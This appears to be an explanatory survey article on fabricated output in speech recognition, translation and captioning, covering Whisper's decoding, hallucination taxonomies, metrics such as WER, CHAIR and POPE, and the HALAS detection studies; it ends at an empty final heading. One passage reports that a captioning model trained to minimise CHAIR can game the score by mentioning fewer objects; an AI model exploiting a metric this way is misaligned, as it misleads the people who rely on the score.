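# Hallucination in speech recognition, translation and captioning

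## Generating text from an input, and what counts as making it up

In speech recognition, machine translation and image captioning, a hallucination, also called a fabrication, is output text that has no support in the input. The input is a recording, a sentence in another language or a picture, and anyone who has it can check the output against it.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, that found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of transcripts. In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023, Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", followed by a second sentence, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May it produced the same first sentence, followed by an instruction to dip "2 or 3 sticks" in egg wash. The first sentence contains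 errors, such as "take" for "pick" and the missing "peanut", but it is based on the speech. The recipe steps that follow match nothing in the clip, though they are the kind of thing that comes next in a cookery text.

### Choosing one word at a time

Systems like Whisper do conditional generation, which means producing text word by word given an input. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_L for the words of the output. The model gives each possible text a probability p(y | x), read as "the probability of y given x", and it builds that number up as a product:

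p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one, given the input and the tokens so far. One of the tokens is an end marker, and the text stops when the model picks it. Whisper could have picked the end marker after "add butter", but it picked another word. Once it had written "In a large mixing", "bowl" was easy to predict even without any sound.

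When the input carries little information about the next word, the earlier words still carry a lot. A model's language-model prior is the probability it assigns to a piece of text before taking the input into account.

Most of these models have two parts, an encoder that turns the input into numbers and a decoder that writes the text. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey of the field, describe how the parts connect. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors h₁, …, h_T, each covering a short stretch of sound. Before writing word i, the decoder compares its current state, which summarises the text so far, with every one of these vectors and gives each a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to one. The decoder then receives the weighted average

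v_i = α₁,ᵢ h₁ + α₂,ᵢ h₂ + … + α_T,ᵢ h_T

and uses it to predict the word. This step is cross-attention. In a good transcript the large weights move along the recording as the words do.

The attention weights must add up to one, so they cannot all drop to zero when a recording is silent. The decoder still receives an average of some vectors, and it must have learned from training to write nothing when it receives this kind of average. The same constraint applies in translation, where the encoder reads the source sentence, and in captioning models that attend to parts of an image.

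### Three designs of recogniser

Recognisers that have an encoder but no decoder usually rely on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the model labels every frame of encoded sound with either a letter (or other text unit) or a blank. A fixed rule merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. In an example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, ten frames labelled s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank give the text "see". The probability of a labelling is the product of p(a_t | h_t) over the frames, where a_t is the label and h_t the encoded sound at frame t. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the labellings that reduce to it.

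Given the encoder's output, the label at each frame does not depend on the labels at the others. A CTC model does not continue from the text it has produced so far, and its output can never contain more labels than there are frames. An encoder that processes the whole recording might still learn some patterns of the language, so CTC weakens the prior but may not remove it.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model, so each word it outputs depends on all the earlier ones. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that such models often beat CTC on accuracy. They also cite work in which the models did very badly on long or noisy recordings, mainly because the matching of text to sound is too loosely constrained. The model stops only when it outputs an end marker, so engineers often have to cap the length of the output. Transducers are a compromise between CTC and this design. One part of a transducer takes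 the text so far as input, as a decoder does, but the model still steps through the audio frame by frame and outputs a blank to move to the next frame.

More recently, developers have added audio encoders to large language models already trained on text. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traced hallucinations in this third design to self-attention, the layers in which a language model weighs the items in its own sequence. Using LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, the paper found that these layers rely too heavily on text tokens. Its own system, AudioSLM, uses a smaller language model and adds cross-attention layers, along with cues about how sound and text line up.

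Based on the equations, it's reasonable to guess that CTC fabricates least and the adapted language models most. The equations can't confirm this ranking, because a strong decoder with a good encoder may still fabricate less than a weak encoder alone.

### Whisper's window and its test for silence

Much of the research on invented transcripts concerns Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. It measures the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, producing 3,000 sets of measurements per window, which an early layer of the encoder reduces to 1,500 vectors.

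Whisper transcribes a longer recording one window at a time, and the timestamps it predicts determine how far it moves to start the next window. A bad transcript in one window can therefore damage the following ones. The decoder can also receive the previous window's transcript as context, which Radford and colleagues wanted it to use to resolve unclear audio. They describe the decoder as "an audio-conditional language model". *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of each token as P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, h, c), where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the text so far, h is the encoder's output and c is a set of prompt tokens, which can specify the task.

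Whisper has a special no-speech token for windows in which nobody talks. Its training data included such windows, and the correct answer for them was this token. When Whisper runs, the probability it gives the token serves as its estimate that the window holds no speech. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone did not pick out silent segments well enough, so they added a second condition. Whisper rejects a segment when both of these hold:

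- the no-speech probability is above 0.6;
- the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote is below −1.

The average log-probability measures Whisper's confidence in its transcription. A value of −1 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Whisper discards a segment only if it assigns a high probability to silence and also has low confidence in the words.

Now suppose that Whisper writes "thank you" over the hum of a fan, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 for the two words and a no-speech probability of 0.9. The average log-probability is about −0.29, well above the cutoff of −1, so the text stays in the transcript despite the high no-speech probability. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper often writes hallucinated text with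 high confidence and that the no-speech probability is often unexpectedly low, so such a segment may meet neither condition for rejection.

### How a strong prior beats weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how a model could come to prefer "thank you" over an empty transcript:

p(text | audio) = p(audio | text) × p(text) / p(audio)

The term p(text) is the prior, and p(audio | text) is the likelihood, which measures how well the text accounts for the audio. Since p(audio) is the same for every candidate text, it drops out when we compare two of them.

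In the fan example, suppose "thank you" has a prior of 0.02 and the empty transcript has a prior of 0.001, as might happen if nearly all the training clips contained speech. If the noise fits both texts equally well, "thank you" is 20 times as probable as the empty transcript. If the audio is 1,000 times likelier when nobody spoke than when someone said "thank you", the empty transcript scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 against 0.02, so it is 50 times as probable. The two texts tie when the audio is 20 times likelier without speech. The model is therefore closer to writing "thank you" when the sound is less informative or the phrase is more common in training.

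Classical recognisers computed the two factors separately, with an acoustic model for the sound and a language model for the text, so engineers could adjust one model without changing the other. Whisper and the other systems above are end-to-end models, in which a single network takes in audio and outputs p(text | audio) directly.

The rule still holds mathematically for an end-to-end model. But Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* that all the terms then depend on the same parameters, so there is no separate language model to take out and inspect. Computing the model's internal prior exactly would require averaging its predictions over every possible recording, which nobody can do. Meng and colleagues approximate the prior by removing the acoustic part. In an encoder-decoder model, they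 drop the averaged sound vector from the decoder's input and see what the decoder predicts from the text alone.

They used this estimate to adapt recognisers to new material. Subtracting the internal prior while adding an outside language model cut word errors by up to 15.5% compared with adding the outside model alone. That suggests the estimate captures something real about the network. However, the experiment did not measure fabrication, and a decoder never runs without its usual input during training. The 20-to-1 sum is best taken as an illustration of how prior and evidence compete, since Whisper does not calculate it.

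### Which errors count as hallucinations

Aparin and colleagues note that hallucination in speech recognition has no agreed definition. The least controversial error to exclude is mishearing, in which the recogniser picks the wrong words for sounds that are in the recording. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser that writes "this guy" for "the sky".

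Omission, in which the system leaves out part of the input, is also usually treated as a separate error. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) exclude it from their study of translation, although they mention earlier work that included it. An omission, such as a lost "not", can do as much damage as an invention, but it adds no unsupported text.

Researchers disagree much more about looping, the erroneous repetition of a word or phrase. Barański and colleagues (2025) count it as hallucination and give the example of a transcript that keeps repeating "New York City". They note that Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, treat it as a different kind of error. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) also excludes meaningless repetition, such as "ay ay ay ay", from hallucination. Koenecke and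 colleagues call loops a common trait of hallucinations, but add that a loop can leave the meaning intact. In one of their clips about Cinderella, Whisper repeats the speaker's statement that she turns up at the ball in the prettiest of dresses.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of transcripts with errors marked by hand, has the most useful way of classifying repeated words. Its annotators tagged the repetition as "looping" if the speaker said the words once and as "looping hallucination" if the speaker never said them. Researchers can therefore include or exclude the first kind when they count hallucinations.

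Whether looping counts as hallucination can greatly change the results. When Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds to clear speech for their 2025 study, about 80% of the hallucinations they detected in Whisper's output involved looping. Their detector searched only for loops and a list of stock phrases, so that share is probably too high. In the HALAS recordings, which are real business calls chosen for their difficulty, looping appeared in 1.1% of outputs on average and hallucination in 30.9%.

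Researchers also disagree about how far the text has to stray from the audio. Frieske and Shi define a hallucination as fluent, coherent text that is "semantically unrelated to the source utterance". The HALAS annotators looked for any text, even a fragment of a transcript, with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. In the bread clip, the recipe step about softened butter is somewhat related in meaning to the remark about bread and peanut butter, so it might not count as a hallucination under a strict reading of Frieske and Shi's definition. The HALAS annotators would mark it, because it doesn't sound like anything in the recording.

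Under the HALAS rule, text does not count as a hallucination if it has a phonetic link to the audio. *Lost in Transcription* uses a stricter labelling scheme, which counts significant changes of meaning as hallucinations but also lists substitutions of similar-sounding words as ordinary errors. If a recogniser writes "fifteen" for "fifty" in a dosage, both descriptions seem to fit, and the label will depend on who is judging.

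The phonetic rule is closer to the basic idea of unsupported text, because it can identify one invented sentence in an otherwise good transcript. Barański and colleagues wrote in 2025 that phonetic and semantic connections are hard to estimate, and avoided the problem by using audio without speech, where any text is a hallucination. The later HALAS work suggests that people, at least, can apply a phonetic test consistently. Pairs of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

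### Categories from translation

A translation shares no sounds with its source, so translation researchers needed other categories. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Its example is a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. Translating it as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination. "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic, because nothing in the source indicates his mood or whether anyone went with him.

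An extrinsic addition can be true, so Ji and colleagues separate faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world). An accurate transcript of a lie is faithful but not factual. A transcript can also be unfaithful because it adds something real. Whisper ended its transcript of one of Koenecke and colleagues' clips, a story about a ball going through a window, by directing readers to the website of FEMA, a real US disaster agency that the speaker never mentioned.

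Translation researchers also classify hallucinations by form. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish detached hallucinations, which are fluent but completely inadequate as translations, from oscillatory ones, which contain repeated phrases. In their detached example, the translation of a German sentence about carrying out checks more intensively begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". They call both types natural hallucinations because they occur on unaltered input. In a hallucination under perturbation, a small change to the source, such as an extra word at the start, drastically changes the translation.

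Guerreiro and colleagues found that complete detachment was too strict a requirement. They split the fluent type by severity, with these examples from German:

| Type | Meaning of the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |
| Strongly detached | Bus and subway tickets are too expensive, above all in Stockholm | A hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, near the station |
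| Fully detached | Go up to the rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" |

Of the 208 fluent hallucinations in the dataset, 90 (43%) were strongly but not fully detached from the source. Defining hallucination as output with no relation at all to the source would have excluded them.

Later authors have kept these names but applied them to different errors. Guerreiro and colleagues say that a mistranslated name or date is not a hallucination, because the system attempted to translate that part of the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala to English, follows their taxonomy but classifies swapped names and distorted numbers as "strongly detached". Two studies that report rates of detached hallucination could therefore be counting different errors.

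The terminology has broadened further with large language models, which sometimes answer in the wrong language or add text around an otherwise fine translation. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses "overgeneration" as a more general term than hallucination for the various kinds of extra text these models produce.

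## How fabricated text is measured

Most studies of speech recognition report the word error rate (WER), which compares a recogniser's output with a correct transcript called the reference:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

S, I and D are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, inserted and deleted, and N is the number of words in the reference.

If the reference has 100 words, a recogniser that gets ten of them wrong (S = 10) has a WER of 10%. So does one that gets all 100 right but adds a ten-word sentence nobody said (I = 10). Counting insertions separately doesn't fully solve this, because a recogniser can write an invented sentence in place of a spoken one, and most of the invented words then count as substitutions. On a silent recording, N is zero, so the WER is undefined, even though any output is fabricated.

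WER also gives every word the same weight. In *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) ran the speech-capable language model Phi-4 on medical recordings. Phi-4 wrote "i feel light headed" for "i feel lightheaded", which gives a WER of 67% because the reference has only three words. It also dropped the "not" from "i can not rotate my neck", which reversed the meaning but counted as only one error in six words. In air-traffic recordings, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* found that WER was inflated when recognisers wrote "23" for "two three".

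### Counting outputs that contain invented text

A more direct approach is to count hallucinated outputs. The hallucination error rate (HER) is

HER = outputs that a judge labels as hallucinations / all test items

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify hallucinations. The model compares the recogniser's output with the reference transcript and labels it "hallucination error", "non-hallucination" or "no error". Its labels agreed with human labels somewhat less often than human annotators agreed with each other.

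Similar WERs can accompany very different HERs. Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same WER on Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) as on medical consultations (19.2%), but its HER was 15.4% on the court recordings and 4.5% on the consultations.

HER depends on how researchers divide the audio, because an item counts once whether it contains one invented word or an invented paragraph. If an hour-long recording yields a single invented sentence, its HER is 100% when the recording is one item and 0.8% when it is split into 120 clips of 30 seconds. The judge also works only from text, not the audio, so it may attribute a mistake in the reference to the recogniser.

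The non-speech hallucination rate avoids both the judge and the reference:

non-speech hallucination rate = recordings without speech that yield any text / all recordings without speech

The rate at which a recogniser outputs text for audio without speech is easy to compute, but it covers only one situation. A recogniser that returned nothing whenever the sound was faint would get a perfect score but miss what quiet speakers say. The result also depends on the sounds and settings researchers choose, and published rates for silent audio conflict.

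### Objects in captions

For captions, researchers can get a similarly clear test by checking only whether the objects in the text are in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has a version per object and a version per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are absent from the image / all mentioned objects

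CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

In one of their examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. Its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, was 0.87, while another model's caption that mentioned the woman and the phone but no bench scored only 0.54.

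CHAIR uses COCO, a collection of photographs that people captioned and labelled for 80 kinds of object. A program turns the words of a generated caption into singular forms and maps synonyms to COCO's categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as one item so that it doesn't count a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both because either one alone produced hallucination rates that were too high. People often write "table" for a coffee table, which COCO doesn't label as a dining table, and they often leave objects out of their captions.

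CHAIR's most obvious limit is that it misses invented objects outside its fixed list of 80 categories. The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an alternative, ALOHa, which uses a language model to extract objects of any kind from the caption, then measures how close they are in meaning to the reference objects.

Matching words without their context also causes both false positives and missed hallucinations. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to spend an afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination, although the caption doesn't say that anyone is there. If an image has one person on the left and the caption adds a second on the right, CHAIR counts no error, because "person" is already on the list of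 objects present.

The wording of the request can change the score a lot. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested several models that combine an image encoder with a large language model. They asked each model for "a short caption" and, separately, for "a brief description". With the second wording, the average length of captions from one model, LLaVA, rose from 64 to 91 words. Its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its CHAIRₛ from 32.7% to 62.7%.

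CHAIRₛ rose partly because longer captions mention more objects. If each mention has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of containing an error, and a caption with ten objects has a 65% chance. This doesn't explain the rise in CHAIRᵢ, which already divides by the number of objects mentioned. In LLaVA's longer captions, a larger share of the objects mentioned were absent from the images.

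A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning less. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model trained to minimise such a score can exploit it by writing captions with fewer objects. They propose a score that combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, with recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. Precision is 1 − CHAIRᵢ. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

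F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high, so an almost empty caption scores badly.

### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues asked the model about objects directly instead of analysing its captions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" It has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones.

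POPE comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version picks them at random. The popular version uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The adversarial version is usually the hardest, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together might answer yes when asked about a refrigerator in a picture of a kitchen without one.

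The main score is F1, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". A model that always says yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, said yes to practically every question and had an F1 of exactly 66.7% on two of the three versions. A model can therefore reach an F1 in the high sixties without using the image, so Li and colleagues also report the share of "yes" answers.

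"Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models" argues that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four prompt wordings, LLaVA's F1 score on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIRᵢ score. But LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions in the paper's main results, and its four F1 scores ranged only from 66.67% to 68.65%. A model that nearly always answers yes will have almost the same F1 score each time, so this comparison is weak evidence of stability.

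Their check against captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions, and InstructBLIP mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no". A wrong "yes" is harder to interpret, because a model may answer "yes" about an absent object and still never mention it in a caption.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, found errors in the answer key by having two people relabel the 500 images. Of the questions with an official answer of "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong. COCO's annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and some parsley as broccoli. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 of 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones. Many models also got more than 90% of both kinds of question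 right, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Even with a correct answer key, the score depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the model's scores for two tokens, "yes" and "no", without reading the text the model writes. LLaVA-1.5 has separate tokens for the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, and in 9,000 questions it never produced either token the shortcut compares. On the adversarial version of POPE, the shortcut counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". F1 was 76.1% with the shortcut and 82.2% when they read the tokens the model produced.

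That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement on adversarial POPE reported in five of the six papers on reducing hallucination that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six describes how the answers were read, so readers can't tell from the papers whether the problem affects the results.

### Similarity and perplexity thresholds

Speech has no equivalent of COCO's object list, so an early attempt at automatic detection compared the meaning of the two texts. Frieske and Shi turned the output and the reference into vectors, o and r, and computed the cosine of the angle between them:

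cos(o, r) = (o · r) / (‖o‖ ‖r‖)

A value near 1 indicates similar texts and a value near 0 unrelated ones. To separate fluent inventions from gibberish they used perplexity,

PPL(W) = (1 / P(W))^(1/n)

where P(W) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and n is its number of words. Fluent text has low perplexity. They classified an output as a hallucination if its WER was above 30, its cosine similarity below 0.2 and its perplexity below 200.

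The rule fits their clearest examples. One recogniser wrote "miller made her roughly" for "millimeter roughly", but the rest of the sentence kept the similarity high. In another case, the reference was a remark about a Captain Lake, and the output was a fluent passage about someone called Annabel.

Frieske and Shi used the rule to compare recognisers trained on 360 hours of audiobooks. One recogniser's training data included mismatched pairs of recordings and transcripts that were all different, while another's included ten mismatched pairs repeated many times. The first had an average WER of 13.9% and the second 15.4%, against 11.4% for a recogniser trained on clean data. When random noise was added at the start of the test recordings, the first recogniser hallucinated more often despite its lower WER, while the second mostly looped.

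The thresholds are less reliable than the idea behind them. Frieske and Shi chose them by looking at how errors were distributed in their own data, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. If a transcript has ten invented words after 100 correct ones, its WER is 10%, so the rule doesn't flag it. Lowering the WER threshold wouldn't help much, because the 100 correct words would keep the cosine similarity high.

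*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* later applied the same thresholds to outputs with a WER above 60 and reported an agreement of 0.00 with a human annotator, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. Agreement of exactly zero is odd, since even random labels would sometimes match, but the thresholds clearly did not transfer to the new data.

### The four SHALLOW scores

SHALLOW, the benchmark that Koudounas and colleagues developed, replaces the single error rate with four scores. All four compare the output with a reference, and lower is better:

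- Lexical fabrication is 0.5 × insertions + 0.3 × substitutions + 0.2 × deletions, each as a share of the words. It rises to its maximum of 1 if the insertion ratio is 1 and the inserted words are not just fillers such as "uhm".
- Phonetic fabrication is the average of three distances between the texts, after a program has converted the words into codes for their pronunciation.
- Morphological error is 0.4 × the difference in sentence structure + 0.6 × a score for mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation.
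- Semantic error is 0.25 × a local score, which compares stretches of one to three words, + 0.75 × a global score for the whole text. The global score takes account of whether the two texts contradict each other.

Insertions have the largest weight in the lexical score because, according to Koudounas and colleagues, they usually have the least basis in the sound. In one of their examples, the reference is "They are playing chess outside" and the output adds "with magical stones". Three of the output's eight words are insertions, so the lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.19. The semantic score is 0.29.

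Changing "He painted the fence" to "He destroyed the fence" gives a lower lexical score, 0.08, but a semantic score of 0.66. Transcribing "They joined us for dinner" as "They came over to eat with us" gives a lexical score of 0.38, twice that of the magical stones example, although the meaning is the same. A recogniser is unlikely to paraphrase like this, but the example shows that a lexical "fabrication" score can be high without any invented content. The semantic score also covers errors other than fabrication, and is 0.61 for the sentence about the neck, where the error is a missing word.

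The four scores are more useful for describing how recognisers differ. Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Canary have almost the same average WER (14.2% and 14.3%), but Canary has the better lexical score (5.4 against 6.7 on a scale of 100) and Whisper has a slightly better semantic one (14.7 against 15.0). The scores mostly rise and fall together when recognition is good, but on bad transcripts one can't be used in place of another. The rank correlation between the lexical and semantic scores is 0.94 at a WER of 10% and −0.45 at a WER of 90%.

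Koudounas and colleagues checked that the scores respond to the right errors using 1,050 sentence pairs that GPT-4o generated for this purpose. Most of the pairs are built around one type of error, and real transcripts are messier. The weights also depend on judgement, and the benchmark covers only English. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) adapts the semantic score to several languages by replacing its English models with multilingual ones, and uses it to measure how far a transcript's meaning has drifted.

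### Human labels for real speech

To find out which of these measures detect hallucinations, researchers need transcripts in which people have marked the invented text. HALAS, a dataset by Barański and colleagues, provides such transcripts for recordings from Earnings-22, which contains 119 hours of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries.

Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on all 57,390 segments of these calls. They removed loops from the transcripts so that repetition would not dominate the ranking. For every segment, they then compared each pair of transcripts, using one as the reference for the other, and averaged the resulting WERs. They ranked the segments by this average and took clips from the top, where the recognisers disagreed most.

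Two of ten paid annotators listened to each clip and applied the phonetic rule described earlier. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.87, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The annotators worked from the audio rather than the transcripts supplied with Earnings-22, which they often found to be wrong. The finished dataset has 3,611 clips, each with seven labelled transcripts.

| Recogniser | Clips with a hallucination | WER | Hallucinations covered by its ten commonest phrases |
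|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

Because the clips were selected as the hardest ones, these percentages do not estimate how often the recognisers hallucinate in ordinary use. Clip length also affects the rates. For the test set, Barański and colleagues kept only clips longer than a second with at least three words, and the average rate there is 22.6%, against 33.6% in the training set. The selection may also have missed some hallucinations. If all seven recognisers wrote "thank you" over the same noise, they would agree perfectly and the clip would fall to the bottom of the list.

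The recognisers rank differently by WER than by hallucination rate. Canary-1B-Flash has by far the highest WER but hallucinates about as often as average, and CrisperWhisper hallucinates least despite a higher WER than Whisper large-v3. Hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, which is what one invented word would produce against a 16-word reference.

Most of the invented text is short and repetitive. On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases account for 55% of its hallucinations, and its 30 most common for 75%. Thirteen phrases appear in the lists of all seven recognisers, including "you", "okay", "thank you" and "question". Earlier work found similar concentration in Whisper's output on recordings without speech. HALAS extends the finding to real speech and recognisers from another company.

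Even a short hallucination can change the meaning of a transcript. Barański and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe, where severe meant that it contradicted or altered the meaning. More than a quarter of hallucinations were severe even for the recognisers whose hallucinations were mostly minor, and more than 38% were severe for both Canary models and Whisper large-v2. GPT-4o mini was consistent when it rated the same case five times, but Barański and colleagues do not report comparing its severity ratings with human ones.

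### Testing the measures against the labels

Barański and colleagues first tested whether simple text scores could separate hallucinated transcripts from the rest. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated transcript gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Most of the scores fell between 0.7 and about 0.8. The best were the character error rate, which is WER computed on letters, and SeMaScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Perplexity reached at most 0.62. The invented text in HALAS is often as fluent as the correct text, so fluency does little to distinguish them.

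They then compared complete detectors, which must classify each transcript as hallucinated or not, on the Whisper large-v3 transcripts in the test set. Here precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated transcripts that the detector flags.

| Detector | Needs a reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
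| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Classifier using seven text scores | Yes | 48.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Classifier using one decoder layer | No | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier using three decoder layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |

The decoder-layer classifiers use values from inside Whisper's decoder at the end of a transcript. They did better than both language models, even though the language models were given the correct transcript. The best one had an F1 of only 56.1%. For every 100 hallucinated transcripts, it found 58 or 59 and wrongly flagged about 50 clean ones.

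Gemini's verdicts were correct for 84.5% of the transcripts, but this accuracy is misleadingly high. Its precision was 50%, meaning it raised as many false alarms as correct detections, so a program that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate.

The language-model judges' poor results matter for HER because GPT-4o mini also supplied its labels. Seven out of ten transcripts that it flagged in HALAS contained no hallucination, according to the annotators. Different definitions could explain some of this disagreement, because the annotators applied a phonetic test and the judge's prompt came from *Lost in Transcription*, which also counts changes of meaning. HALAS clips are also unusually hard. Even so, it is safer to use an HER from such a judge to compare recognisers than to treat it as an absolute rate.

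The decoder-layer detectors scored higher on artificial material. The three-layer version had an F1 of 77.3% on speech to which researchers had added non-speech sounds. A detector tested only on such audio may therefore look better than it would on real conversations.

### Improving the detectors

In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to improve each type of detector for Whisper large-v3. They also measured how the detectors perform without a reference.

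| Type of detector | F1 with a reference | F1 without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using text features | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Language model, best prompt | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Classifier using decoder states | Not needed | 62.1% |
| Text features and decoder states combined | 68.3% | Not available |

With a reference, individual text scores worked fairly well. Even WER, despite its flaws, had an AUC of 0.81. This differs from the 100-word example partly because most of the clips are short, so a few invented words change the rate a lot.

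The best single feature for detecting fabricated text without a reference was the number of characters per second, with an AUC of 0.68. Too much text for the length of the audio can indicate fabrication. A list of phrases that Whisper often invents was almost useless on its own, with an AUC of 0.54, presumably because people on business calls also say "thank you". Checking that the phrase was missing from the reference raised the AUC to 0.78.

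Jasiński and colleagues raised the language model's F1 to 49.3% by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Adding the list of common invented phrases to the prompt raised it to 56.2%, and ten worked examples raised it to 58.7%. Removing the reference erased all of these gains.

The decoder-state detector is a small neural network that reads the decoder's internal values at every step of the transcript. It flags hallucinations about as well as the text classifier does with a reference, and its test F1 is 62.1%. (The paper's text also gives 65.5%, but that figure matches the cross-validation results on training data.) A classifier based on Whisper's own warning signals did far worse, with an F1 of 23.6%. It used Whisper's average log-probability, its no-speech probability and a check for repetitive text. The decoder's internal values evidently contain information that Whisper's built-in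 checks don't use.

The combined detector has the best precision, 71.0%, because its two parts make partly different mistakes. The text classifier, the language model and the decoder-state detector all missed the same 12% of hallucinations, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the".

### Detection in use

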